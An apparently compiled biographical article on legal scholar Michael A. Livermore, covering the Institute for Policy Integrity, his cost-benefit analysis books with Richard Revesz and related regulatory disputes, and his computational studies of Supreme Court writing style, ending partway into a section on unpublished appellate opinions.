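# Michael A. Livermore: Legal Career, Books and Present Posts

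## How did Livermore go from NYU law student to head of a regulatory institute?

Michael A. Livermore is an American legal scholar who has taught at the University of Virginia School of Law since 2013. Before that, he helped found the Institute for Policy Integrity, a think tank at New York University (NYU) School of Law, and ran it for its first five years. He is best known for defending cost-benefit analysis as a tool of environmental protection, mostly in work written with Richard Revesz, and for using statistics to study legal texts.

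According to his CV, Livermore earned a bachelor's degree in English from the State University of New York at Albany in 2000 and a law degree from NYU in 2006. At NYU he was managing editor of the law review, won the school's Law and Economics Prize and was a Furman Academic Scholar, in a programme that had sent fourteen alumni into tenure-track professorships by 2013. He then spent a year as a postdoctoral fellow at the school's Center for Environmental and Land Use Law (2006–07) and a year as a clerk for Judge Harry T. Edwards of the D.C. Circuit (2007–08), the federal appeals court in Washington that hears many of the lawsuits over federal rules. In 2009 he and Edwards published an article on the pitfalls of empirical studies of how appeals judges decide cases, a kind of study Livermore later ran himself.

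### How a federal rule gets made

Congress tends to write environmental and safety laws in broad terms and leave an agency to set the specifics, such as how much soot is allowed, from which chimneys, and by what year. The agency publishes a draft rule and opens it to public comment. Anyone may write in, and the agency must answer the significant points before it issues a final version. For a big rule, it must also prepare a cost-benefit analysis, which adds up the expected gains and losses, in money where possible. Executive Order 12866 sets the threshold at an effect on the economy of $100 million a year. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House, reviews the rule and the analysis and can send them back for more work. Opponents can still sue over the final rule, and a court may strike it down if it finds the agency's reasoning arbitrary.

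An outside group can influence this process in several ways. If an agency ignores a serious comment, its opponents can use that against it in court. An economist at OIRA may catch a mistake in the agency's cost-benefit analysis, particularly if somebody has pointed it out. And under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how agencies work, anyone may petition an agency to write a rule it has not proposed. Money helps less here than in an election, and the scarce resource is people who can find the flaws in a long economic analysis.

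Environmental groups had few such people in the 1990s. In 2020, Revesz described in *Promoting Rationality at the Institute for Policy Integrity* his time on a panel that advised the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) on its methods of economic analysis. Industry groups sent capable lawyers and economists to the meetings, but environmental groups mostly stayed away, "unwilling or unable to use economics to make their case".

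### From a class to an institute

Revesz was dean of NYU Law and taught the environmental law class that Livermore took as a student. The two began work there on *Retaking Rationality* (2008), a book urging environmentalists to use cost-benefit analysis instead of fighting it. NYU Law's *Michael Livermore ’06 joins faculty of University of Virginia School of Law* (2013) says they founded the institute soon after the book came out, with Livermore as executive director and Revesz as faculty director. Livermore was only two years out of law school, so having the dean as co-founder presumably helped.

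Revesz lists four goals for the new body: to publish scholarship on policy questions, press government to make better decisions, teach other organisations to argue in economic terms, and train students and young professionals. The third is the least common for a think tank, and the institute acted on it early. Around 2009 it advised lawyers at Planned Parenthood, the reproductive health organisation, who wanted to use economic analysis in their legal arguments.

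While director, Livermore also wrote columns for the environmental magazine Grist. Grist's *Articles by Michael A. Livermore* includes one on what Cass Sunstein, President Obama's nominee to run OIRA, should do on his first day. In another, Livermore argued that Obama could set up a cap-and-trade system without Congress. Under cap and trade, the government limits total emissions and lets polluters buy and sell shares of that total. The column contains an early form of the argument in the institute's most ambitious filing, the climate petition of 2013.

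### Prison safety

An earlier project concerned sexual abuse in detention rather than the environment. The Prison Rape Elimination Act of 2003 required the Attorney General to issue national standards against such abuse, but barred any standard that would impose "substantial additional costs" on prison authorities. A commission proposed standards in June 2009, and the Department of Justice hired the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton to estimate what they would cost. The firm estimated about $6.5 billion at the outset and another $5.3 billion a year. The department did not ask it to estimate the value of preventing the abuse.

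The institute sent the department a brief on this gap. In *Prison Rape*, an article for the *New York Review of Books*, Stannow and Kaiser (2010) took up its argument that nobody can tell whether a cost is "substantial" without knowing the benefits. They added that the Attorney General, Eric Holder, had a legal duty to weigh costs and benefits together, but had commissioned no study of the benefits and apparently did not plan to. Both writers were campaigning for the standards, so they were not neutral about prisons, but they had no stake in the institute's reputation.

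Five months later, the Department of Justice's *Initial Regulatory Impact Analysis for Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2011) estimated the benefit of avoiding a single assault. The department then ran a break-even test, which calculates how far the yearly harm from prison rape must fall to cover the yearly cost of the standards. The number of victims would have to fall by 0.6 to 0.9 per cent in prisons and by 2.8 to 4.2 per cent in jails. For the final rule, the department's *Prison Rape Elimination Act Regulatory Impact Assessment* (2012) put the harm at no less than $52 billion a year. The four most expensive groups of standards came to $372 million a year, about 80 per cent of the total cost, which implies a total of some $465 million. On those figures, reducing the harm by less than one per cent would cover the cost of the standards.

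Some commenters argued that if the rule broke even so easily, a stricter one might do more good, and that the Department of Justice should have looked for the version with the largest net benefit. The department replied that it could bind only federal facilities. Under the Act, a state that declined to comply would lose 5 per cent of its prison-related grant money, and a county jail or private prison would face no such penalty. Even the standard with the largest estimated net benefit would achieve little if prisons declined to adopt it. This is a decent answer, and the final standards were mostly stricter than the proposed ones anyway.

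It is unclear how much the institute contributed to this outcome. It made the right argument early, and the department eventually reached the same conclusion. But Executive Order 12866 required an estimate of benefits anyway, and by the time the rule was proposed, the institute was one voice among many. The proposal drew more than 1,300 comments, several hundred of which dealt with costs, benefits or the department's analysis. Human Rights Watch (2011) submitted 63 pages, including criticism of the cost-benefit analysis.

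### The section 115 petition

The climate petition was bolder, and it shows how little an agency has to do when it does not want to act. By 2013 Congress had failed to pass a climate law. The institute had already asked EPA in 2009 to create a trading scheme for vehicle fuels. In *Shifting Gears*, it argued that the agency could go further and cap emissions from both vehicles and fixed sources under section 115 of the Clean Air Act, a short and obscure provision on pollution that crosses borders.

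On 19 February 2013 the Institute for Policy Integrity submitted its *Petition for Rulemakings and Call for Information*, which formally asked EPA to find that greenhouse gases met the conditions of section 115, to require every state to revise its clean-air plan accordingly, and to advise the states on flexible methods such as markets. Livermore lists the petition among the selected filings on his CV.

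The argument runs through the conditions in order:

- EPA must have received reports from a "duly constituted international agency". The institute pointed to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two United Nations bodies had set up to assess climate science.
- Those reports must give EPA reason to believe that American emissions help to endanger health or welfare abroad. Here EPA had done much of the work itself. In 2009 it had issued its "endangerment finding", a formal conclusion that greenhouse gases threaten Americans' health and welfare, and had relied partly on the IPCC to reach it. The United States produced about 18 per cent of the world's greenhouse gases.
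- The foreign country must give the United States "essentially the same rights" over its own pollution. EPA had accepted in 1981 that Canadian law did so, in a dispute over acid rain, and the petition argued that Canada's newer statute carried the same terms forward. One such country was enough.

The institute argued that once all these conditions are met, the statute requires EPA to act. If EPA disagreed, the petition proposed using the Act's rules on the stratosphere as a second-best option, and regulating one industry at a time as a third.

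The appeal of section 115 was the prospect of one programme for the whole economy. Industry-by-industry regulation needs a separate rule, and years of work, for power plants, then cement, then refineries. But hardly anyone had used the section, and the petition could cite only two court cases on it, both about acid rain. Section 115 also relies on state plans that exist mainly to meet national limits on the concentration of a pollutant in the local air, and in 2008 EPA had read the law as tying the two together. Such a limit makes little sense for carbon dioxide, because the gas spreads around the globe and no state can lower the concentration over its own territory. The institute therefore spent several pages arguing that EPA could order new plans without setting such a limit, and that the agency had once thought so too.

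It also threatened to sue if EPA ignored or refused the request, as Power Magazine's *EPA Urged to Regulate GHG Emissions of Existing Sources* reported at the time. EPA did not answer the petition for almost eight years. On 19 January 2021, the last full day of Donald Trump's first term, EPA administrator Andrew Wheeler rejected the section 115 request along with petitions from other groups. Inside EPA's *EPA Opens Door To Novel CO2 NAAQS After Withdrawing Petition Denial* (2021) quotes his reason, which was close to the difficulty above. He said that section 115 suits local pollutants that the places emitting them can control, and that greenhouse gases are not pollutants of this kind. He left the petition's fallback requests open and said EPA was already regulating greenhouse gases under those provisions.

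The refusal lasted six weeks. Wheeler's aides tried to get it onto EPA's website before the change of government. *Inside the Trump EPA's final moves on climate* (Bogardus, 2022) describes emails in which a career official told them, at 11:58 on the morning of Joe Biden's inauguration, that the incoming team would have to look at it. In March the new leadership withdrew the denials because, it said, the agency had not "fully and fairly" assessed the issues. *EPA reverses last-minute Trump denial of greenhouse gas petitions* (Guillén, 2021) notes that this did not mean the agency would grant the petitions, and that section 115 had never been seriously tested. In May 2022 a spokesman for the institute told Bogardus that it had heard nothing since (*EPA blocks bid to review basis for climate regs*).

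EPA rescinded the 2009 endangerment finding on 12 February 2026, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Legal Analysis*. Anyone reviving the petition's section 115 argument would now have to rely on the IPCC's reports to meet the second condition, without the agency's agreement. The petition did not lead to a rule, but it kept the idea under discussion, and Livermore returned to the idea in a 2020 book chapter on EPA's duties under section 115.

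### The clinic, and the move to Virginia

From 2009 Livermore also co-directed the Administrative and Regulatory State Clinic, where NYU law students learned the practical side of administrative law. The school later renamed it the Regulatory Policy Clinic. According to Revesz, students in the renamed course work with the institute's lawyers and economists on every stage of federal rulemaking. They help write public comments and amicus briefs, which are arguments that outsiders submit to a court in someone else's case.

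NYU Law credited Livermore with making the institute "a respected voice in often contentious debates" and with dozens of high-impact projects. This is weak evidence, because the law school was praising its own centre. EPIC's *Michael Livermore*, a biography from his time as a visitor at the University of Chicago, similarly counts "dozens of regulatory proceedings", but that figure probably came from Livermore himself. Better evidence from his years as director shows a more modest influence. Campaigners borrowed the institute's reasoning on prisons, and the trade press treated its climate petition as news. The institute's clearest successes in court came after Livermore, who had built it, was no longer running it. In 2016, for instance, a federal appeals court acknowledged the institute's brief when it upheld the government's use of the social cost of carbon, an estimate in dollars of the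 damage from each extra ton of carbon dioxide.

He left for the University of Virginia in July 2013 but stayed on as a senior advisor to the institute, where his work included a case about offshore oil. Since 2009 the institute had been telling the Interior Department, which leases the seabed to oil companies, that it ignored "option value", the value of being able to wait before doing something irreversible. Suppose a tract has even odds of being worth $200 million or, after a spill or a fall in prices, minus $100 million, and a year's delay will reveal which. Leasing today is worth $50 million on average. Waiting, and leasing only if the news is good, is worth $100 million on average, or slightly less after accounting for the delay. An agency that checks only whether leasing today is profitable will approve the sale and lose about half the value.

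Livermore set out the argument in a 2013 article, "Patience is an Economic Virtue", and then took it to the D.C. Circuit, where he represented the Center for Sustainable Economy in a challenge to the government's 2012–2017 leasing plan. The judges left the plan in place in 2015 but, according to Revesz, acknowledged that option value would matter in future, once agencies could more easily quantify it. The department's next draft programme, also published in early 2015, included twelve pages on option value and related ideas, in language that Revesz thought very close to the institute's own. The ruling and the draft came too close together for the ruling to explain much of the change. If the institute did influence the department, six years of comments and the lawsuit itself are more likely causes.

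## What did Livermore and Richard Revesz argue about cost-benefit analysis?

In the offshore oil case, Livermore accepted the government's economic method but argued that the government had applied it badly. He and Richard Revesz had been making that kind of argument since 2008, mostly in books. Revesz was dean of NYU Law from 2002 to 2013 and later ran OIRA, which the two had criticised for years, under President Biden until January 2025. They have written or edited three books together for Oxford University Press. They also co-wrote a casebook, *Environmental Law and Policy*, with Caroline Cecot and Jayni Foley Hein, which reached its fifth edition in 2024.

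### Retaking Rationality

In *Retaking Rationality* (2008), Revesz and Livermore blamed environmentalists for part of America's failure to protect its environment. Ronald Reagan had ordered agencies in 1981 to weigh the costs and benefits of major rules, and every later president had kept some version of the order. Environmental groups saw the method as an industry weapon and left the technical disputes to industry, as Revesz had seen on the EPA panel. The methods increasingly favoured industry, which confirmed the environmentalists' suspicions and gave them another reason to stay away.

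Livermore and Revesz thought this boycott was a mistake. Cost-benefit analysis was not going to disappear, so staying out only let the other side decide how agencies would do it. They also argued that the bias came from particular bad habits, and that if analysts dropped them, the analysis would often support stricter protection. *Revesz on Rehabilitating Cost-Benefit Analysis*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, summed up their advice as "mend, not end".

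The book lists eight such habits, which the authors call fallacies. Three of them matter a good deal for the later disputes.

Livermore and Revesz rejected the assumption that all unintended consequences are bad. If a fuel-economy rule leads carmakers to build lighter cars and more people die in crashes, analysts rightly count those deaths against the rule. But a rule can also have unintended benefits, as when equipment that removes mercury from chimney smoke also removes soot. The two argued that an analyst who looks for hidden harms must look just as hard for these co-benefits, the gains from a rule beyond the one its drafters wanted.

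Livermore and Revesz also addressed discounting, economists' practice of reducing the value of future gains by a fixed percentage for each year of delay. The government then used two rates, 7 and 3 per cent. Preventing $1 million of damage a century from now is worth about $1,150 today at 7 per cent and about $52,000 at 3 per cent. The two saw a case for discounting harms within one person's lifetime, but objected to treating future generations the same way, because those people would then count for less merely for being born later.

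The third fallacy is that industry cannot adapt. Forecasts of compliance costs tend to assume that firms will keep using today's technology. *Whither Rationality?* (Hsu 2022), a review of the pair's later book, gives the example of acid rain, where the widely accepted estimate of the actual compliance cost is about a tenth of what the electricity industry's trade group predicted. Jonathan Adler, a law professor who reviewed the same book for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has a good reply. He cites a government study of past rules, which found that agencies tend to overestimate benefits too, and overstate the ratio of benefits to costs more often than they understate it. On that evidence, correcting only the costs would make the results worse.

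Livermore and Revesz edited *The Globalization of Cost-Benefit Analysis in Environmental Policy* (2013), a collection on whether developing and emerging countries could use the method. The broad answer was that they could, but that it would work well only with local data, trained analysts and some attention to who gains and who loses. Livermore and Jennifer Rosenberg wrote a chapter on that last problem, since a project such as a dam may benefit a country overall and still ruin the village underneath it.

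### Reviving Rationality

By the time the third book came out in December 2020, the political parties had partly switched positions on cost-benefit analysis. The Obama administration had used it to defend strict rules on soot, car emissions and methane. At a panel discussion transcribed in UVA Law's *Livermore Reviving Rationality*, Livermore said that Obama's opponents responded by dropping arguments about costs and benefits and complaining instead of a "war on coal". Meanwhile, many environmental groups had come to accept the method. In NYU Law's *Rationality, the sequel*, a 2021 interview, Revesz said that the first book had tried to persuade progressives of views that were then close to Republican orthodoxy.

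Much of *Reviving Rationality* condemns the first Trump administration. Livermore and Revesz charged that its agencies picked whichever method gave the answer they wanted, and changed methods from rule to rule. They did not object to deregulation as such, and even thought that poor work had spoiled some decent opportunities for it.

Revesz gave the panel the example of transfers, in which money merely moves from one party to another. Economists count a transfer as neither a cost nor a benefit, because the payer's loss cancels the recipient's gain. When the administration cut the royalties that companies pay for fossil fuels from federal land, it counted the companies' savings as a benefit without subtracting the Treasury's loss. It also weakened protections for students defrauded by for-profit colleges, this time counting the Treasury's savings and ignoring the students' loss. Revesz said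 this meant the administration preferred coal companies to the Treasury and the Treasury to student borrowers.

Livermore and Revesz proposed to "double-down" on Obama's approach, as Adler quotes in his Cato Institute review, and tie cost-benefit analysis more closely to a progressive agenda. They wanted OIRA to look at the rules that agencies fail to write as well as those they submit. Revesz called for a standard way to measure how costs and benefits fall on rich and poor. Presidents Clinton and Obama had asked agencies to consider this distribution, with little result.

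In the book, Livermore and Revesz describe cost-benefit analysis as guardrails that keep governments of both parties from swerving too far. Their best evidence came from the courts. In the NYU Law interview, Revesz said that administrations usually win about 70 per cent of the legal challenges to their rules and that Trump's had won only 20 per cent. He attributed this to disrespect for science and economics. That probably explains some of the losses, but judges also throw out rules for skipped procedures or lack of legal authority, so the figure does not show how much poor economic analysis contributed.

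### The mercury rule

Livermore and Revesz's most striking example of inconsistency was the treatment of co-benefits. The administration justified weaker emission limits for cars with predicted gains in road safety, which were co-benefits for EPA because the agency has no power over vehicle safety. Yet EPA set co-benefits aside when it reconsidered its rule on mercury from power plants.

EPA had issued that rule in December 2011 for plants that burn coal and oil. According to EPA's *Mercury and Air Toxics Standards* (2015), the rule would save thousands of lives and prevent more than 100,000 heart and asthma attacks a year. The agency estimated the costs and benefits in its *Regulatory Impact Analysis for the Final Mercury and Air Toxics Standards* (2011) and repeated the figures in its *Compliance Cost, HAP Benefits, and Ancillary Co-Pollutant Benefits* (2020). The figures are yearly amounts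 for 2015, in 2007 dollars, and the last two rows are calculated by subtraction.

| | 3% discount rate | 7% discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $9.6 billion | $9.6 billion |
| Benefit from less mercury | $4–6 million | $0.5–1 million |
| Co-benefits, mostly from less soot | $37–90 billion | $33–81 billion |
| Balance without co-benefits | –$9.6 billion | –$9.6 billion |
| Balance with co-benefits | +$27–80 billion | +$23–71 billion |

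Dudley (2012), a former head of OIRA under George W. Bush, told a Senate committee that the rule's cost was between 1,500 and 19,000 times its benefit if co-benefits were excluded. When co-benefits are included, the rule returns roughly four to nine dollars for each dollar spent.

The mercury figure is tiny partly because EPA put a monetary value only on the harm to children whose mothers ate freshwater fish caught recreationally. It left out shop-bought fish, effects on the heart, and other toxic pollutants such as arsenic and lead because it lacked data. The co-benefits arise because the same controls also cut fine soot and sulphur dioxide. Avoided early deaths make up over 90 per cent of the co-benefits' value.

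In 2020 EPA concluded that regulating these toxic pollutants was not "appropriate and necessary", the test in the Clean Air Act. It argued that because the test concerns toxic pollutants, only the benefits of reducing those should count. In the same memo, EPA acknowledged that Circular A-4, the White House's guidance on economic analysis, required it to estimate all benefits. EPA kept the emission limits in force despite its finding, which the Biden administration reversed in 2023.

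The legal argument deserves more respect than Revesz gave it. Adler, who was also on the UVA Law panel, said that a statute's wording should sometimes affect how an agency treats co-benefits. Revesz replied that he knew of no statute telling agencies to ignore indirect benefits. Still, it is reasonable to ask why EPA should clean up soot through a mercury rule when it has other powers over soot. EPA's position is weak as economics, though, because the benefit of preventing a death hardly depends on which pollutant would have caused it.

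The soot figures are less certain than they look. EPA took the link between soot and death from two long-term health studies, neither of which fully covered the cleaner air that Americans were breathing by 2016. About 73 per cent of the estimated benefit fell at or above the lowest soot level in one study, but only 11 per cent did so in the other. Eleven per cent of even the highest estimate is $9.9 billion, which barely covers the cost. But discarding the rest requires a very strong assumption, that soot below those levels does no harm at all. EPA's cost estimate was probably too high as well. One consultancy put the cost at about $2 billion a year in the first years of the rule.

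The Supreme Court had already heard a case on the rule, *Michigan v. EPA* (2015). EPA had made its initial decision to regulate without considering cost, and the Institute for Policy Integrity supported the agency. As Revesz recounts, the institute argued that nobody can meaningfully estimate the cost before the agency has designed the limits. This was a slightly awkward position for advocates of cost-benefit analysis, and EPA lost 5–4. But the majority also wrote that no regulation is "appropriate" if it does "significantly more harm than good". Revesz later cited that line to explain why the Trump administration could not simply abolish cost-benefit analysis.

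### Objections and replies

Many environmentalists object that cost-benefit analysis puts prices on things that have none. Grist's *The efficient wasteland*, a critic's reply to an essay by Revesz, cites a rule on power-plant pollution that EPA expected to save over 13,000 lives in 2010 and prevent 180,000 lost school days. These benefits were valued at almost $57 billion and almost $8 million, respectively. The critic argued that the dollar figures are less informative and hide some odd choices. Most of the lost school days were given no value because the children's mothers had no paid work to miss.

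The law professor Lisa Heinzerling had argued more generally in 1998, in a passage that Hsu quotes, that if the numbers only reflect disputed choices about values, people might as well debate the values directly. Douglas Kysar, who responded to the pair's work in *Politics by Other Meanings* (2011), had similarly argued in *Discounting, On Stilts* that analysts claim to settle questions they have already answered in their assumptions. For example, anyone who picks a discount rate of 7 per cent rather than 2 has largely decided how much to do for people a century from now.

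In *Rationality or Rationalism?*, published on The Volokh Conspiracy, Alexander Volokh doubted that some of the questions in cost-benefit analysis make sense, such as what it is worth not to dam the Grand Canyon. An economist can ask what people would pay to keep the canyon or what they would accept for losing it, and the answers may be very far apart.

In *Retaking Rationality Two Years Later* (2011), Livermore and Revesz replied briefly to both Kysar and Volokh. Revesz gave a persuasive answer on pricing at the UVA Law panel nine years later. Regulators once believed that pollutants were harmless below some threshold, so a limit set there would protect everyone. Scientists now think most pollutants have no such threshold. Zero pollution would mean closing most of the economy, so somebody has to choose how much to allow, and any choice trades lives against costs whether or not anyone writes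 down a price. This argument answers the idea that society can avoid the trade-off, but it does not really answer Kysar, because the choice still depends on assumptions that economics cannot supply.

Amy Sinden, a law professor at Temple University, raised a harder objection at the panel. She had examined 45 cost-benefit analyses of major EPA rules from 2002 to 2015. In 80 per cent of them, the agency had no figure for whole categories of benefit that it called important, significant or substantial. Without a total for the benefits, an analyst cannot find the rule with the largest net benefit. Sinden asked why anyone should prefer this method to simpler ones, such as setting a goal and finding the cheapest way to reach it, or requiring whatever controls are feasible.

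Livermore replied that welfare economics is about making people better off and does not require putting a number on everything. He said analysts must use judgement where figures are missing, guided by four decades of practice that he compared to the common law. Revesz criticized the alternatives. He argued that finding the cheapest way to reach a goal does not help anyone choose the goal, and that a test of what firms can afford protects firms that ought to close. He gave the example of mercury thermometers, which he said nobody needs now that digital ones work better and are safer.

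Sinden had also asked whether a method that relies on so much judgement could restrain an agency any better than the alternatives. Livermore called this the more powerful part of her question, but his answer was incomplete. There may be no complete answer, since in the mercury rule a single decision about which benefits to count changed the result by tens of billions of dollars.

The complaint that the method favours industry in practice rests partly on where the cost estimates come from. Sinden wrote in 2005 that regulated firms often supply them and inflate them. The Grist critic went further, arguing that low values for life and high discount rates had been there from the beginning, and that the officials who used them were hostile to regulation. The critic therefore expected better arguments from environmentalists to achieve little. The Obama years count against this view, since by 2011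 Livermore and Revesz could point to an administration that had embraced the method while pursuing stricter rules. But this followed a change of president, and the critic had said that nothing would improve without "a fundamental political change".

Conservatives also had complaints. DeMuth and Ginsburg (2010), who had both headed OIRA under Reagan, called the first book a "jarring combination" of polemic and careful argument in *Rationalism in Regulation*. Adler's criticism for the Cato Institute is more useful. Obama's Clean Power Plan of 2015 aimed to cut power-sector carbon emissions to 32 per cent below their 2005 level by 2030. EPA never enforced it, yet by 2019 emissions had already fallen by 33 per cent. EPA had credited the plan with cuts that happened without it. This is only one case, but it is a reason for caution about any method that relies on forecasting what industry would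 do without a new rule.

### Circular A-4 and the value of clean air

Revesz had a chance to put some of the programme into practice while running OIRA, which is part of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). In November 2023, OMB issued a thorough revision of Circular A-4, which dated from 2003. According to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell, OMB dropped the 7 per cent discount rate and adopted a default of 2 per cent, falling to 1.1 per cent for effects in the late 2100s. It also gave agencies fuller guidance on assessing who gains and who loses. At a steady 2 per cent, preventing $1 million of damage a century from now is worth about $138,000 today, some 120 times as much as at 7 per cent. Cordes (2026), one of eight outside reviewers of the draft, thought that two decades of new research justified a substantial update.

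According to OMB's *Regulatory Matters*, the revision applied to proposed rules from March 2024 but to most final rules only from 1 January 2025. Trump returned to office that month, and in February OMB rescinded it and restored the 2003 version. Kemp and Van Doren (2025) note in *How Should We Value the Future?* that Trump also directed agencies to stop considering the social cost of carbon, which the institute had spent years defending.

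A larger setback came on 12 January 2026, when EPA announced in its analysis of a rule on combustion turbines that it would stop putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine soot and ozone. EPA said its earlier practice had often given the public "false precision and confidence", as quoted in Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026). Under Biden, EPA had estimated up to $77 in health benefits for each dollar spent on reducing soot. An agency spokeswoman, quoted in The New York Times' *E.P.A. to Stop Considering Lives Saved by Limiting Air Pollution* (2026), said that "not monetizing does not equal not considering". Revesz told the paper that the approach would make it impossible to justify any rule protecting public health.

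Taken literally, the spokeswoman had a point. Livermore and Revesz had insisted for years that benefits count even when they have no dollar value, and EPA's worry about false precision is similar to Heinzerling's. But EPA still puts dollar figures on costs. Under the new practice, almost all of the mercury rule's $37–90 billion in co-benefits would be left out of the totals, and $9.6 billion in costs would be weighed against a few million dollars in benefits and a written description of the rest.

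Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* rejects each of EPA's arguments. It finds the change inconsistent with the agency's guidelines and with Circular A-4. It also points out that reductions in deaths from soot and ozone have accounted for most of the benefits of all federal regulation for several decades. In November 2026, the environmental law professor Dan Farber was still complaining in *Regulatory Blind Spots* that agencies were overlooking key benefits of the rules they were rolling back.

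It is unclear whether the courts will intervene. Jeff Holmstead, who ran EPA's air office under George W. Bush, told NPR that agencies must consider both costs and benefits, but that there is "no legally enforceable requirement" to do it in any particular way, in remarks his law firm republished (Bracewell, 2026). If he is right, the guardrails depend largely on each administration's willingness to follow its own manual.

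## What did Livermore turn to at Virginia, and what has he done with Dan Rockmore?

Livermore joined the University of Virginia as an associate professor in 2013 and became a full professor in 2018. In 2019 he won the law school's Carl McFarland Prize for outstanding research by a junior faculty member. His CV also lists visiting professorships at Chicago in autumn 2016 and Duke in autumn 2019, and a research chair in Paris in 2023–24.

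He continued to write about his earlier subjects. Besides the later books with Revesz, he wrote "The Perils of Experimentation" (2017) for the *Yale Law Journal*, an article with Daniel Richardson on administrative law in an era of partisan volatility, and another with Mauricio Guim on where the idea of rights for nature goes wrong. In 2021 he and six co-authors reported to a federal advisory body on mass, computer-generated and fraudulent public comments.

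At Virginia, Livermore turned to computational legal analysis, which applies statistical methods to the text of opinions, statutes and other legal documents. He has done most of this work with Dan Rockmore, a professor of mathematics and computer science at Dartmouth College. Rockmore also belongs to the external faculty of the Santa Fe Institute, an interdisciplinary research centre in New Mexico. In 2012 Rockmore and three colleagues measured how writing style evolved in literature. Livermore spoke at a Dartmouth workshop on patterns in the humanities in August 2014. By February 2015 he and Rockmore had posted a draft paper with Keith Carlson, a Dartmouth doctoral student in computer science, that applied Rockmore's technique to the Supreme Court.

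### Writing style on the Supreme Court

Livermore told Dartmouth (2015) that reading every Supreme Court decision, at one an hour, would take about twelve years of full-time work. In *A Quantitative Analysis of Writing Style on the U.S. Supreme Court*, Carlson, Livermore and Rockmore (2016) used a computer to analyze 25,407 decisions by 110 justices between 1792 and 2008, including roughly 8,000 dissents.

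Nobody owns the copyright in a judicial opinion, but the commercial databases that lawyers use restrict machine reading in their terms of service. A nonprofit called Public.Resource.Org had put a free copy of the opinions online, but their authors and dates were not easy to identify. The team therefore had people download the cases year by year, then separated majority opinions from dissents and matched each to its author. Livermore's CV lists a 2019 brief on behalf of 36 computational law scholars in a Supreme Court case between the nonprofit and the State of Georgia.

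The main method counts how often opinions use 307 "function words", such as "the", "of", "although" and "whereby", which writers use whatever their subject. People differ in how often they use these words, and scholars have long relied on such counts to work out who wrote disputed texts, including the *Federalist Papers*. For each justice, Carlson and colleagues divided the count for each word by the total for all 307, which gave 307 shares that add up to one.

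They then compared the lists using a standard measure called Kullback–Leibler divergence. If *aᵢ* is justice A's share for a given word and *bᵢ* is justice B's, the divergence of A from B is

D(A‖B) = Σ *aᵢ* ln(*aᵢ* / *bᵢ*)

The divergence is zero when the lists are identical and grows as they differ. If there were only two words, and A used them in a 60–40 split while B used them equally, the divergence would be 0.0201 from A to B and 0.0204 from B to A. Because the two directions can differ, the team averaged them and rescaled the result into a similarity score between zero and one.

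Justices wrote most like their contemporaries. Similarity fell by roughly 4 to 5 per cent for each additional year between two texts, a rate that would halve it in about sixteen years. The team looked for a cause inside the Court, with little success. Party made no clear difference. The most cited justices generally did not have more influence on later style, though citations seemed to increase the influence of those who had written little. Dissents differed from majority opinions even when the same justice wrote both, so the growing number of dissents may explain part of the change in style over time.

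Carlson and colleagues also measured "friendliness", the percentage of positive words in a justice's opinions minus the percentage of negative ones. By this measure the Court has become steadily grumpier, and this was the result that got attention. Among the 92 justices who wrote at least 100,000 words, the date of service accounted for 61 per cent of the variation in friendliness. Seven of the ten least friendly justices sat on the Court in the 2000s. The rise of dissents does not explain the trend, which was just as strong in majority opinions alone. But the list of about 7,000 positive and negative words came from research on customer reviews, and a word that sounds hostile in a review may be routine in a criminal appeal. The team advised "a healthy dose of skepticism", partly because the tone of words changes over two centuries.

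The opinions also became easier to read, by about three school grades per century, according to the usual formula based on the length of words and sentences. An earlier study comparing 1931–33 with 2009–11 had found the opposite, which shows how much such a result can depend on the years chosen.

### Did the clerks do it?

The most contentious question concerned law clerks, the recent graduates who work for a justice, usually for a year. William Rehnquist, later Chief Justice, had raised doubts about their influence in a 1957 magazine article. If clerks draft the opinions, a justice's style should vary more from year to year as the clerks change. The Court might also sound more uniform, because the clerks resemble one another more than the justices do.

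Carlson and colleagues found both patterns. The Court's opinions within a given year had become more alike over time. Using a statistical test, the team dated a shift in this trend to 1926, soon after clerks began to move from taking dictation to assisting with legal work. In a separate analysis of 65 justices, those with more clerks had less consistent styles from year to year. The number of clerks alone accounted for 63 per cent of the variation.

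This is suggestive, but clerks grew gradually in number and importance during the twentieth century, when much else was also changing, and the team admitted that it could not rule out other causes. The link between extra clerks and inconsistency was also statistically significant only up to about 1940, which is odd if clerks do more of the drafting now. The team's explanation was that once every justice had several clerks, one more made little difference.

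Carlson and colleagues also cite some contrary evidence, an unpublished study by Ian Sulam. He compared opinions from 1986 to 1993 with memos by the clerks and found that nearly all the opinions looked more like the justice's work than the clerks'. However, his samples of the justices' style included their opinions from the previous term, which other clerks may have drafted.

Dartmouth noted that *The New York Times* covered the draft in May 2015, under a headline about the opinions' growing "size, accessibility and testiness". In *Style versus substance* on SCOTUSblog, a site that follows the Court, Frost reported evidence that justices were relying more heavily on clerks to draft opinions. That goes slightly further than the study, which measured style and had no direct evidence of who wrote what. In *The Lawyer in Your Computer*, a University of Virginia School of Law podcast episode,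 Livermore was asked which justices had more of their own voice. He said the team did not have enough data to tell.

### The missing nine-tenths

The second study matters more because it challenges the data behind decades of research. Federal appeals courts usually decide cases in panels of three judges. To find out whether politics affects judging, researchers compare panels of Republican and Democratic appointees. The comparison depends on courts assigning cases at random, which should give each kind of panel a similar mix of cases, so any difference in outcomes should come from the judges.

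But researchers have mostly used published opinions, the ones that set binding precedent. According to *Invisible Adjudication* (2018), nearly 90 per cent of federal appeals decisions are "unpublished". In the Fourth Circuit, which covers Virginia and its neighbours, the figure was 96.3 per cent in the year to September 2016. Judges help decide which opinions to publish, so the published cases may not be a random sample even if cases were assigned at random.

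In a made-up example, two panels each hear 100 similar asylum appeals and grant 20. The first panel publishes ten of its grants and ten of its refusals. The second publishes two grants and eighteen refusals. Someone who reads only the published opinions will conclude that the first panel grants half of its appeals and the second a tenth, although both grant a fifth.

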